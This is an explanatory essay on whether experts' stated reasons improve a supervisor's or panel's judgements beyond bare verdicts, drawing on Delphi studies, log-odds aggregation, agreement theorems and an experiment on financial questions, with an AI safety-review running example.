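# Rationales or verdicts: what a panel or a supervisor learns when experts explain their judgements

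## What verdicts and rationales are, and who learns from them

Governments, companies and laboratories often ask several experts about a question that nobody can settle by direct measurement. They can collect only the experts' answers, or they can also ask for the reasons behind them. Reasons take time to write and read, so they need to improve the conclusion enough to justify that time. Suppose three reviewers examine an AI system before its release, and each reports that it is 80% likely to be unsafe. Each may have found a separate fault, or one may have found a fault and the other two repeated it after reading her memo. The three numbers are the same in both cases, but whoever decides on the release should presumably worry more about three faults than about one fault reported three times. How much more should they worry, and would the reviewers' reasons show which case it was?

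### The terms, and the forms they take

An expert is any person or AI system that has information on a question and reports on it. The expert's bare answer is a verdict, and the expert's stated reasons for it are a rationale. The supervisor is the person or system that receives the reports and must reach a conclusion or give feedback. Aggregation means turning several reports into one judgement. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper on how to reward experts for explaining themselves, uses much the same vocabulary. It adds a principal, who wants the answer and rewards the supervisor for getting it right, though one person can be both principal and supervisor.

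A verdict can be a label ("unsafe"), a vote, a probability or an estimate of some quantity. The choice affects how useful rationales appear. A reviewer who votes "unsafe" may be 51% or 99% sure, and a paragraph of reasons often makes clear which. A probability would do the same with very little extra effort. Even if an experiment finds that reasons beat votes, a probability might still have done as well. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore compare rationales with reported beliefs, a more demanding baseline than yes-or-no votes.

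Rationales vary more than verdicts. The most familiar form is free text. Forecasting tournaments produce a lot of it, because participants often add a short justification to their probabilities for future events. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analyses 55,463 of these justifications, which average about 60 words. In one tournament season, the organisers showed selected rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel platform, who rated their usefulness. The rated tips in the analysis averaged 133 words, so the rationales that people read may be much longer than those experts usually write.

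An expert can also mark the passages that support the verdict. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked people to highlight the phrases, such as "the romance was enchanting", that made a film review positive or negative. Marking is simple, but it doesn't explain how a passage supports the verdict. Two annotators marked overlapping parts of a sentence saying that a film had numerous flaws but still held together, one to support a positive verdict and the other to support a negative one.

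A list of premises is between these forms. A reviewer might write that the system completed a forbidden task in 3 of 40 tests, that the release version has no filter against that task, and that users will therefore be able to repeat it. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets of explanations, uses the term "structured" for explanations in ordinary language that are not entirely free-form. A list is practical because a colleague can tick off what she already knew.

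Finally, a language model can write out reasoning before or after its answer. This reasoning looks like free text from a person, so readers may treat it as a report of how the model reached the answer. *Teach Me to Explain* reports that Jacovi and Goldberg object to the word "rationale" even for marked passages, because it implies human-like intent and so attributes human social behaviour to AI systems. Under the weaker definition above, a rationale is a stated reason. Whether it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the verdict, is a separate question for people as well as models.

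Rationales of the same form can also differ in content. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, sorts the explanations in language datasets into mechanism, evidence and procedure. For the safety reviewers, these would roughly be explaining how a test log leads to the verdict, pointing to the relevant lines of the log, and giving steps for judging any such log. Tan also warns that explaining may take a different and often deeper understanding than predicting. If so, an expert with an excellent record of verdicts can still give poor rationales.

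### Where the practice comes from

Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces the Delphi procedure to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, were testing how well groups of experts predict. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, reported an experiment about ten years after it took place, according to Brown (1968) in *Delphi Process*. Seven experts answered five questionnaires, roughly a week apart, on how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. After the first questionnaire, interviewers asked each expert to explain the reasoning behind the estimate. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about 3 times at the end, so the experts came closer to agreement, though their estimates did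 not necessarily become more accurate.

Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967) describes a version in which the experts answer privately, the organisers send back a summary, and the median of the last round becomes the group's answer. Only experts far from the median have to justify themselves. Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) has a similar rule that experts whose answers fall outside the middle half must defend or reconsider them. Nobody following that rule would ask the three safety reviewers for a reason, since none of them is an outlier. Brown describes a variant in which everyone gives reasons. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend it in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* because people with similar forecasts may have different grounds for them. People who choose the same label for a pair of sentences also explain it differently, and *LiTEx* (2025) sets out eight categories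 of reasoning to describe those differences.

In machine learning, Zaidan and colleagues proposed another use for rationales in 2007. Annotators would give a learning program the reasons for their answers as well as the answers, so that it could learn from fewer examples. Explanations have since become part of proposals for supervising AI systems. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Srinivasan and colleagues think their own scheme could be useful in debate and in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check.

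### Four possible learners

A claim that "explanations help" is incomplete unless it specifies who or what they help. Delphi circulates experts' reasons to help the other experts, annotator rationales are meant to help train a model, and debate is meant to help a judge. Writing reasons may also help the expert who writes them.

Writing a rationale may lead the expert to reconsider her judgement. Srinivasan and colleagues assume in their model that it never changes her belief, which already sums up everything she knows. This assumption makes the value of sharing easier to isolate, but it is not a finding about people. An expert who has to write down her reasons might notice a gap in them, or she might start to favour whichever reason is easiest to put into words.

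The other experts can use a rationale to separate evidence they already had from evidence that is new to them. They may also find a consideration they had overlooked, as Helmer and Rescher, quoted by Brown, hoped experts would in Delphi. But circulated rationales can also spread misinformation, and Dalkey observes that a group holds at least as much of it as any one of its members.

The supervisor's position is different because she often knows less about the subject than the experts advising her. Their reasons could show her that two reports rest on the same test, or that a confident verdict rests on very little evidence. They could also lead her to accept a wrong answer. The measure that counts for her is the accuracy of her own conclusions, including in cases where the expert was mistaken.

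A rationale gives a model extra data to train on. Zaidan and colleagues deleted phrases marked as rationales from film reviews and trained a classifier to be less sure of its answer on the shortened text, which raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% with their largest training set. According to *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022), the size of any gain for models that process natural language depends on how much information the explanation contains and how much of it the learning process can absorb. Whether people would find the explanation convincing does not affect the gain.

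Different learners take different things from a rationale such as "The system failed the credential test in the March report." A fellow reviewer who has read the March report learns that the verdict contains nothing new to her, which may be what she needed to know. A supervisor who has never heard of the credential test may learn nothing, or may simply be impressed. The writer already knew what the rationale says. A model trained on thousands of such sentences might learn to weigh credential tests properly, or might only learn to produce more of them. An experiment on one of these learners is therefore weak evidence about the rest. The film-review result, for example, gives little reason to expect that people would judge films better after reading the marked phrases.

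### Adding evidence, scoring forecasts, and the average to beat

Probabilities are awkward to combine directly, so much of the theory works with log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about −1.39 at 20%. If pieces of evidence are independent once the true answer is fixed, their effects on the log-odds add up. If a supervisor starts at 50%, one piece of evidence might take her to 75% by itself (odds of 3 to 1, log-odds 1.10) and another to 67% (2 to 1, log-odds 0.69). Together they give log-odds of 1.79, which is odds of 6 to 1, or 86%.

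A supervisor who combines experts' reports should count their shared starting point only once. In the model of Srinivasan and colleagues, the final log-odds are the starting log-odds plus the shift from each independent piece of evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 10% instead, and two experts each see a different one of those same pieces of evidence. One will now report 25% and the other 18%. Applying both shifts to the shared starting point gives 40%, higher than either report. Adding the two reported log-odds would count the low starting point twice and give about 7%.

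All of this assumes that the experts' evidence is separate. If they share some of it, adding their shifts counts the shared part more than once. This is the problem of overlap, and verdicts alone generally do not show how much the evidence overlaps in a particular case.

Testing a method of combining reports requires scoring the resulting probabilities against what happened. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no motive for "playing the system". The version commonly used for yes-or-no questions averages the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score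 worse. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 from reporting 80% and 0.20 from reporting 100%.

Brier summed the squared gaps over all the categories, both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones for a yes-or-no question. His ten sample forecasts of rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, these scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

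A rationale has no such score because it cannot be checked against a later event, as a forecast of rain can. Its contribution to accuracy appears only in the forecasts of people who have used it.

Those forecasts have to beat the simple average, which weights every expert's probability equally and ignores their reasons. The average is easy to compute and performs well. For any question, its Brier score equals the average of the experts' individual scores minus the variance of their forecasts. If two experts say 60% and 90% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, a mean of 0.085. Their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. So the average does at least as well as a randomly picked expert would in expectation, and strictly better whenever the experts disagree.

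Rowe and Wright use this kind of baseline when they compare Delphi panels with the combined estimates of people who never interact. In their count of studies, Delphi did better in 12 and worse in two, with two ties. It would be a mistake to credit the whole margin to reasons, because they also note that the feedback in most experiments was means or medians without arguments.

The average can never lie outside the range of the verdicts, a limitation that reasons might remedy. For the two experts at 25% and 18%, the average is about 22%, though their combined evidence supports 40%. For the three safety reviewers, it is 80%, however many faults they found between them.

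## Working out what reasons could add to the verdicts

### Three identical reports

In the earlier example of the three safety reviewers, suppose everyone starts from 50%. Each reviewer reports that the system is 80% likely to be unsafe, so each finding multiplies the odds by 4. If the reviewers found three separate faults, and the findings are independent given the true answer, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, which is 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If two reviewers relied on the same test and the third ran her own, only two findings count, and the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If all three relied on one test, the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability stays at 80%.

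A supervisor who has only the three numbers must give one answer for all of these cases, and the best answer depends on how likely she thought each case was. Suppose she thought them equally likely, and any one test points the right way 80% of the time. Reviewers who share a single test always agree, but reviewers with three separate tests all agree only 52% of the time, so their agreement is some evidence that they share a source. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities are 45% for one test, 31% for two and 24% for three, and her best estimate that the system is unsafe is 88.7%. Her expected Brier score is 0.100, which would fall to 0.093 if she could learn from the reviewers' reasons which case she was in.

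That is a small improvement. Most of the remaining error comes from the tests, which are wrong one time in five, and knowing who relied on which test doesn't make them more accurate. But the same information can change a particular decision. If the company cancels any release that is more than 90% likely to be unsafe, a supervisor who puts the probability at 88.7% lets this one go ahead, but she would have cancelled it if she had known there were two or three separate findings. If the company cancels anything above 50%, she cancels in every case, so knowing the reasons wouldn't change her decision.

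### Why more detail cannot hurt an ideal reader

An expert works out her verdict from her evidence. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, the verdict therefore carries no more information about the true answer than the evidence does. A theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s extends this to decisions. If someone could produce a second report from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, then a reader who maximises her expected payoff does at least as well with the first, whatever she has to decide. A supervisor with the experts' full evidence could work out the verdicts herself, so she should do at least as well as a colleague who has only the verdicts.

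This holds on average but can fail in a single case. If three independent tests are each right 80% of the time, all three will be wrong about a safe system 0.8% of the time. When that happens, a supervisor who learns that the tests were independent will be more confident in the wrong answer.

A supervisor may gain nothing from the reasons of a single expert. If she shares the expert's prior beliefs and has no evidence of her own, the expert's probability already sums up everything in the evidence that bears on the question. The reasons start to matter when she has to combine that probability with other information, such as another expert's probability or her own reading of the same file.

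Real readers don't meet the theorem's assumptions. An ideal reader knows how likely each possible rationale would be if the system were safe and if it were unsafe, but few supervisors could say how much more often an unsafe system fails the credential test than a safe one. Real readers also spend time on worthless paragraphs that an ideal reader would set aside, and may come away impressed. The theorem also assumes that the reasons are extra evidence added to the same verdict. If an expert judges differently because she has to explain herself, or chooses her reasons to persuade, the supervisor is looking at a different report, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The theorem sets an upper limit on what reasons could be worth, and a particular supervisor may get much less.

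### A model of overlapping evidence

Srinivasan and colleagues calculate how much an ideal reader would gain when overlap is the only thing that makes reasons useful. The calculation does not depend on their payment scheme.

In the model, evidence comes in pieces called atoms. Each atom belongs to a specific set of experts. For example, experts 1, 2 and 4 might share one that nobody else has. The atoms are independent given the true answer. An expert's evidence is the sum of her atoms. Her verdict shows only this sum, but her rationale shows each atom, so a reader who has seen the other rationales can tell which atoms are new. The experts report in turn, and each sees all the earlier reports.

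In the model, ρ (rho) is the share of evidence that any two experts have in common, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the experts are equally well informed and that their evidence follows a bell curve around the truth. On average, each expert's evidence shifts the log-odds towards the true answer by the same amount, which can serve as a unit called "one expert's worth of evidence".

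Without rationales, a reader does best after t reports by adding up the shifts and multiplying the sum by 1/(1 + (t − 1)ρ). For five experts with ρ = 0.5, this weight is 1/3, so the expected total is 5 × 1/3, or 1.67 experts' worth.

With rationales, the reader counts each new atom in full and ignores repeats. The total now also depends on a second number, α (alpha), which measures how quickly later experts run out of new things to say. From the second expert on, expert t is expected to add (1 − ρ) raised to the power 1 + (t − 2)α. If α = 1 and ρ = 0.5, each expert adds half as much as the one before, and the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 1.94. As α approaches 0, the model approaches the case where all the overlap is common to everyone. Half of what each later expert says is then unique to that expert, so the total is 1 + 4 × 1/2, or 3.

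The difference between 1.67 and 3 is so large because the ideal reader can't separate the common half of the evidence from the private halves when she sees only verdicts. She wants to count the common half once and each of the five private halves once, but she has to scale down each report as a whole. At a weight of 1/3, she counts the common half 5/3 times, which is too much, and each private half only 1/3 of a time, which is far too little. If one expert's worth of evidence moves even odds to 4 to 1, 1.67 experts' worth moves them to about 10 to 1 (91%), 1.94 to about 15 to 1 (94%) and 3 to 64 to 1 (98.5%).

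The same formulas give these totals for five experts at other levels of overlap:

| Overlap (ρ) | Verdicts only | With rationales, new evidence runs out fast (α = 1) | With rationales, all overlap common to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 3.05 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the total with rationales is never lower than the total without them, and that they are equal only at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. At ρ = 0 there are no repeats to remove, so the weight is 1 and adding the shifts is correct. At ρ = 1 every report is the same, so the weight is 1/t and the reader learns only what any one expert could have told her. The gain peaks at fairly modest overlap, with ρ a little under 0.2 when new evidence runs out fast and about 0.3 when all the overlap is common.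 A larger expected shift doesn't guarantee better forecasts, because the variance of the shift grows too. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore prove separately that the reader's expected score also rises, using a rule that scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

In this model, adding experts is a poor substitute for getting their reasons. Without rationales, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 when ρ = 0.5, however many experts the supervisor consults. When new evidence runs out fast, the total with rationales has the same limit but approaches it with far fewer experts. In that case, it would take 31 experts giving only verdicts to match five who explain themselves. If all the overlap is common to everyone, no number of experts giving only verdicts could match even three who give rationales.

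The model makes both rationales and bare verdicts look more informative than they may be in practice. It defines a rationale as showing exactly which atoms an expert holds, which a typical 60-word forecasting justification is unlikely to do, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave experimental tests to future work. It also assumes that the reader of bare verdicts knows ρ. A reader who took five experts with ρ = 0.5 to be independent would add up their shifts at full weight, and would typically end at about 1,000 to 1 when the verdicts justified 10 to 1.

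The zero gain at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 also depends on knowing ρ. The supervisor of the three safety reviewers does not know whether they found three faults or one, so she could gain from their reasons even if ρ is actually 0 or 1. In the model, a rationale is useless on its own because finding repeats takes at least two lists, but the lists could be short. She would need only the name of the test each reviewer relied on. She could also estimate what the experts share by asking each one to predict the others' answers.

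### The case for exchanging verdicts alone

Work that began in the 1970s suggests that rational people do not need to give reasons at all. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence. They then see different evidence and arrive at new probabilities for some event. If these new probabilities are common knowledge, so that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, then they must be equal, even if they are based on quite different information.

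Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how the two people could reach the agreement that Aumann's theorem describes. They take turns stating their current probability, and each revises after hearing the other's. If there are finitely many things either could have observed, they eventually agree.

They reach agreement by treating each other's number as a clue to what the other must have seen, rather than by splitting the difference. A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with dice. Two people each roll a die out of the other's sight and estimate the chance that they rolled the same number. The dice are slightly loaded, so that the faces from one to six come up 16.4%, 16.5%, 16.6%, 16.7%, 16.8% and 17.0% of the time. Someone who rolled a six thinks a match is 17.0% likely. A listener who knows how the dice are loaded can tell from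 that verdict alone that she rolled a six, so her reasons would add nothing.

With perfectly fair dice the code fails, because both people say 1/6 whatever they rolled. They agree at once, and neither learns anything. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew that exchanging verdicts can give a different answer from pooling the evidence, but they call such examples "rare". They show that, with probability 1, a single step of revision reaches the answer that pooling would give. Exceptions can occur only when different observations lead to exactly the same probability, and almost any small change to the prior would make those probabilities differ.

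This is less reassuring in practice, because the code for the loaded dice depends on tenths of a percentage point and on knowing exactly how the other person's die is loaded. If both people round to whole percentages, every face from two to six comes out as 17%. Experts do round, and few know what each colleague would have said after every possible observation.

The conversation need not take too long. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proves that two people with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, except with probability δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson had expected to find the opposite. For a gap of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, this is on the order of 1,000 messages, each as short as two bits. The number does not depend on how much the two people know, so two specialists with decades of experience need no more messages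 than two novices. Telling each other everything they know could take the specialists years.

Aaronson also shows how far this is from ordinary conversation. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. Most people in her place would expect Bob to move a little, perhaps to 10% or 15%. But if both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, because she should expect his evidence to leave her own estimate unchanged on average.

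The calculations are demanding too. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) points out that Aaronson reduces taking part in the exchange to computing correct probabilities for any evidence that either side might have observed. His procedure for people with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. He accepts that the procedure is not practical.

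The common prior is a strong requirement as well. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) calls it "a very powerful assumption" and studies agreement between people and AI systems without it. A supervisor who does not know an expert's prior cannot tell how much of an 80% verdict comes from evidence and how much from the prior, but the expert could explain this in a sentence.

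A supervisor also can't easily tell from the numbers whether an exchange has finished. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, prove that any finite series of stated probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people, provided that neither contradicts the other's claim to be certain. In one of their examples, two people take turns saying 1/4 for four turns, and then both say 3/4. The repeated answers still convey information, because each time one person says 1/4, the other can rule out observations that would have made the speaker certain. An outsider who stopped reading after the fourth turn would mistake 1/4 for the pair's final answer.

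### Agreement and accuracy

Aaronson sets aside whether the answer the two people agree on is any good. He notes that two people who ignored their evidence and both said 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages.

Even ideal reasoners can agree on an answer that their combined evidence doesn't support. In another example from the forum review, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. After exchanging these numbers, they settle on 93.96%. But if they saw the same flip, the right answer is still 90%, and if they saw different flips, it is almost 99%. They are in the same position as the supervisor at 88.7%, and they could find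 the right answer by telling each other which flip they saw.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) show in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* that two people who nearly agree are also close to the answer they would reach by pooling all their evidence, however little they have said, provided their evidence is substitutable. Evidence is substitutable if learning one person's part improves the estimate less when you already have the other's. This must hold at the start and after any partial disclosure that narrows down what each person might have seen. They measure accuracy as the average squared distance between a person's estimate and the estimate she would make if she had both people's evidence.

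The theorem also holds for other ways of measuring a gap, which matters for rare disasters. If one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10 billion, the squared gap between them is tiny, though most people would say they disagree strongly. The theorem covers measures that treat this disagreement as large.

This is consistent with the calculation for overlapping evidence, because the coin example fails the condition for substitutes, even though a second copy of a test result is worth less than the first. Once Abigail and Benjamin have both reported 90%, learning which flip Abigail saw is a great help, but only to someone who already knows which flip Benjamin saw. The value of knowing one source comes from comparing it with another. So even where the evidence mostly has diminishing returns, the facts about who shares what with whom may not, and bare verdicts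 tend to leave those facts out.

### Two experts with one bit each

Frongillo and colleagues also use an example in which verdicts convey no information. Two experts each hold one bit, a 0 or a 1, from separate fair coin tosses, and are asked whether the bits match. Whichever bit an expert holds, the other is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, so both report a 50% chance of a match. Each already knew the other would say this, so neither changes their estimate, however many times they exchange verdicts. They agree perfectly, even though their two bits together are enough to answer the question with certainty.

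No rule for combining the two numbers can help the supervisor, because the numbers are the same whether or not the bits match. Her expected Brier score is 0.25, the same as if she had no experts. If both experts tell her their bits, it falls to 0. One reason is enough to achieve this, because once the first expert says "mine is a 1", the second knows the answer and can report a verdict of 0% or 100%. In the model of overlap, by contrast, a single rationale has no value.

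A safety review could have this structure. One reviewer knows that the release version contains filter A but doesn't know which attacks are in circulation. Another knows of an attack that gets past only filter A but doesn't know which filter the company chose. If the company was equally likely to have chosen filter A or B, and the attack was equally likely to work against either, both reviewers would honestly report a 50% chance that the attack would work. A supervisor who averaged their reports would conclude that they had found nothing.

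A small change in the probabilities breaks the exact tie, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis would predict. If the second expert's bit is a 1 with probability 51%, the first expert says 51% when she holds a 1 and 49% when she holds a 0, so an ideal listener can work out her bit. But a human listener would take either number to mean "I don't know". It is unclear how often real panels hold evidence of this kind. Pure cases are probably unusual, but weaker versions seem likely wherever experts each examine a different component, because a fault may depend on how two components interact.

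### When reasons can pay

A supervisor can check in advance how much learning about overlap in the experts' evidence could change her estimate. For the three reviewers, with equal verdicts and an even prior, the estimate must lie between 80%, if they share all their evidence, and 98.5%, if they share none. If she would make the same decision anywhere in that range, she doesn't need to know who relied on which test.

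If the decision could change, reasons are worth considering when the experts' evidence partly overlaps or when she can't tell how much it overlaps. Reasons add little if each expert reports a probability, she knows the probability each started from, and she knows either that they worked from separate data or that they all read one report and nothing else. If she only needs to know how much the evidence overlaps, a list of sources may be enough.

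Evidence that is informative only in combination needs a different check, because it can move the answer outside that range and the verdicts may not show this. The supervisor should look at how the experts divided the work. If one reviewer studied the filters and another studied the attacks, and both give verdicts near 50%, she should ask them what they found.

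## Measuring what a reader learns from a reason

The calculations so far concern an ideal reader. An actual supervisor could learn less from a reason, or could abandon a correct answer because of it. To find out, you can give some readers a verdict and others the same verdict with its reason, then compare how often each group is right. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this standard to explanations of AI models, valuing an explanation by how much it is expected to improve a specified decision. They also define the best performance anyone could achieve with the explanation. If readers fall far short of that, the explanation contained information they failed to use.

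Asking readers whether they like explanations is a poor way to measure what they learn from them. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), people who saw two conflicting explanations found them more useful than a single one, but they were not significantly better at detecting misinformation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that participants in an experiment on lending decisions undervalued explanations even when these made their decisions more accurate.

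### Fifteen financial questions

Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), in *Explanations*, ran a large experiment of this kind with members of the American public. In the first stage, 466 speakers answered 15 multiple-choice questions about finance, each with a correct answer or one that financial economists broadly agree on. One question asked whether savings that earn 1% a year will buy more, the same or less after a year of 2% inflation, and another asked whether actively managed funds outperform passive ones after fees. For each question, the speakers recorded an explanation, then chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They made 6,910 usable recordings, with a median length of 26 seconds.

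The speakers could win a $10 bonus if a randomly chosen listener answered the question correctly, so they had no reason to persuade the listener of an answer they doubted, and the listeners knew this.

In the second stage, 1,103 listeners answered the same questions. For each question, a listener chose an answer, saw a randomly chosen speaker's answer, and then chose again. Chance determined whether the listener also heard the speaker's explanation. Listeners could win a bonus too, and it might depend on either answer, so they had a reason to take both seriously. To enlarge the comparison group, Graeber and colleagues added people from two follow-up experiments who had also seen only a speaker's choice.

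Seeing the choice alone raised accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, from 55.4% to 59.5%. Seeing the choice and hearing the explanation raised it by 7.5 points, from 55.2% to 62.7%. In the 2024 abstract, explanations "strongly" improve accuracy, but Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026) changed this to "somewhat" in a later version, which seems a better word for a difference of 3.4 points.

### Learning and unlearning opportunities

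A reader who already agrees with the adviser has little reason to change her answer, so most of the effect has to come from pairings in which they disagree. A pairing is a learning opportunity if the reader is wrong and the adviser is right, and an unlearning opportunity if the reverse is true. In the experiment, 21.2% of the pairings were learning opportunities and 20.3% were unlearning opportunities.

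Hearing an explanation made listeners more likely to switch to a right answer but had little effect on how often they switched to a wrong one. In learning opportunities, listeners switched to the speaker's right answer 42.8% of the time when they saw only the choice and 55.8% when they heard the explanation. In unlearning opportunities, they switched to the speaker's wrong answer 23.1% of the time without the explanation and 22.9% with it. On average, hearing the reasoning for a wrong answer did not help people who already knew the right one spot the mistake, although the margin of error leaves room for an effect of two or three points in either direction.

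Explanations favoured right answers in this way on 14 of the 15 questions. The advantage was largest, at 25.9 points, on a question about compound interest. The exception was a question about how volatility affects a stock option's value, where the estimate was slightly negative.

### What persuasion is worth

These rates lead to a simple accounting rule. A reader's accuracy rises each time she takes a learning opportunity and falls each time she gives in to an unlearning opportunity. The verdict alone already causes some of this switching, so the gain from adding reasons depends on how much they change it:

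Gain from reasons = (share of learning opportunities × change in switching there) − (share of unlearning opportunities × change in switching there)

For the financial questions, this is 21.2% × 13.0 points, minus 20.3% × −0.2 points, or about 2.8 points. The actual difference in final accuracy was 3.2 points. The rule leaves out pairs in which both people were wrong, 23.5% of the total. In these pairs, 3.8% of listeners who heard an explanation ended up with the right answer, compared with 2.0% of those who saw only the choice, which accounts for the other 0.4 points.

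Suppose a reason raises switching by 10 points whether it is right or wrong. The gain is then 10 points times the difference between the share of learning opportunities and the share of unlearning opportunities. That difference equals the adviser's accuracy minus the reader's, because cases in which both are right count equally towards each person's accuracy. The reason therefore helps only a reader who is less accurate than her adviser. In the experiment, speakers and listeners came from the same population and were about equally accurate, so such reasons would have produced almost no gain.

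Suppose a supervisor is right about 60% of systems and an expert about 80%, and that their errors are independent. Learning opportunities then make up 32% of cases (0.4 × 0.8) and unlearning opportunities 12% (0.6 × 0.2). If a reason made the supervisor 10 percentage points more likely to switch to the expert's verdict in both kinds of case, it would raise her accuracy by 2 points. If their accuracies were reversed, the same reason would lower hers by 2 points.

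Even the first result is a weak argument for collecting reasons, because the supervisor could get the same benefit by deferring to the expert more often. If she always adopted his verdict, she would be right 80% of the time. Reasons are worth collecting when they help her tell which of his verdicts to adopt. To measure this, she needs to count both kinds of switching, since a trial that recorded only how often people followed the expert could not distinguish good judgement from deference.

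The rule treats all errors as equally bad. If releasing an unsafe system is much worse than delaying a safe one, the supervisor should calculate the gain separately for unsafe and safe systems and weight each gain by how bad the corresponding error is.

### Confidence, voice and argument

Graeber and colleagues tested whether a confidence rating would have worked as well as an explanation. Most of the 713 new listeners in their experiment saw the speaker's choice and confidence rating but no explanation. These listeners switched to right answers 43.4% of the time and to wrong ones 22.4% of the time, almost the same rates as people who saw only the choice.

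This is evidence that a probability would not have done as well as a reason, but it is limited because the speakers' confidence ratings gave listeners little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence was 71.8 when the speakers were right and 62.4 when they were wrong. An expert whose confidence tracks her accuracy more closely could give a much more useful number.

The explanations also worked in writing, though less well. In a version with 917 other participants, those who read a transcript switched to right answers 50.9% of the time and to wrong answers 22.0% of the time. Reading a transcript had about 62% of the effect of hearing the recording. These were transcripts of speech, including the "ums", so a memo an expert wrote might work better or worse.

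To find out why explanations for right answers were more persuasive, Graeber and colleagues had research assistants identify the arguments in every recording, then classified each explanation by its best argument. A sound argument has true premises that support its conclusion, at least loosely. A fallacious argument is relevant but has a false premise or a conclusion that does not follow. The table shows how common each type of explanation was and how much it changed switching compared with seeing only the choice.

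| Best argument in the explanation | Share when the speaker was right | Change in switching to the right answer | Share when the speaker was wrong | Change in switching to the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 55.8% | +18.8 points | 4.7% | too few cases |
| Fallacious | 10.5% | +12.1 points | 51.0% | +4.6 points |
| Irrelevant | 17.7% | +4.5 points | 22.6% | −10.1 points |
| None | 16.0% | +3.5 points | 21.8% | −2.3 points |

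The rate of switching to wrong answers did not change because two opposite effects cancelled out. Fallacious arguments made listeners more likely to give up a right answer, while irrelevant ones made them less likely to adopt the speaker's answer. For example, 57.2% of the explanations for the wrong answer about investment funds argued that active managers can react to the market. Hearing that argument was associated with a 32.1-point rise in switching to the wrong answer.

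This matters for a panel of specialists, who presumably give few irrelevant arguments. If their wrong verdicts mostly come with relevant but faulty reasoning, nothing would offset the effect of that reasoning, and explanations could lead the supervisor to abandon correct answers more often.

### Rich explanations

The type of argument accounts for at most a quarter of the advantage that explanations gave to right answers. Graeber and colleagues found a better predictor, which they call richness. They had GPT-4, a language model, score each explanation from 0 to 10 on how detailed, comprehensive, logically structured, nuanced and suited to the context it was. Explanations for right answers scored 0.76 standard deviations higher on average than those for wrong answers, and this gap accounts for about 60% of the advantage.

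But listeners followed rich explanations that were wrong almost as readily as those that were right. A one-standard-deviation increase in richness went with 11.4 points more switching in learning opportunities and 9.5 points more in unlearning opportunities. Richness was useful mainly because people who knew the answer tended to explain it more fully.

In an experiment added to a 2026 version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues varied the richness of the explanations' language. Richer wording increased imitation even among explanations that independent annotators judged to contain identical arguments. So a speaker can become more persuasive without having a better argument, and a language model can presumably supply the richer wording.

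If editing software made explanations for wrong answers as rich as those for right answers, switching to wrong answers would rise by about 7 points, at 9.5 points per standard deviation. Unlearning opportunities were 20.3% of pairings, so accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points, more than half of the 2.8-point gain. This rough calculation assumes that the correlation in the original recordings is causal, so it is only a guide to the size of the risk.

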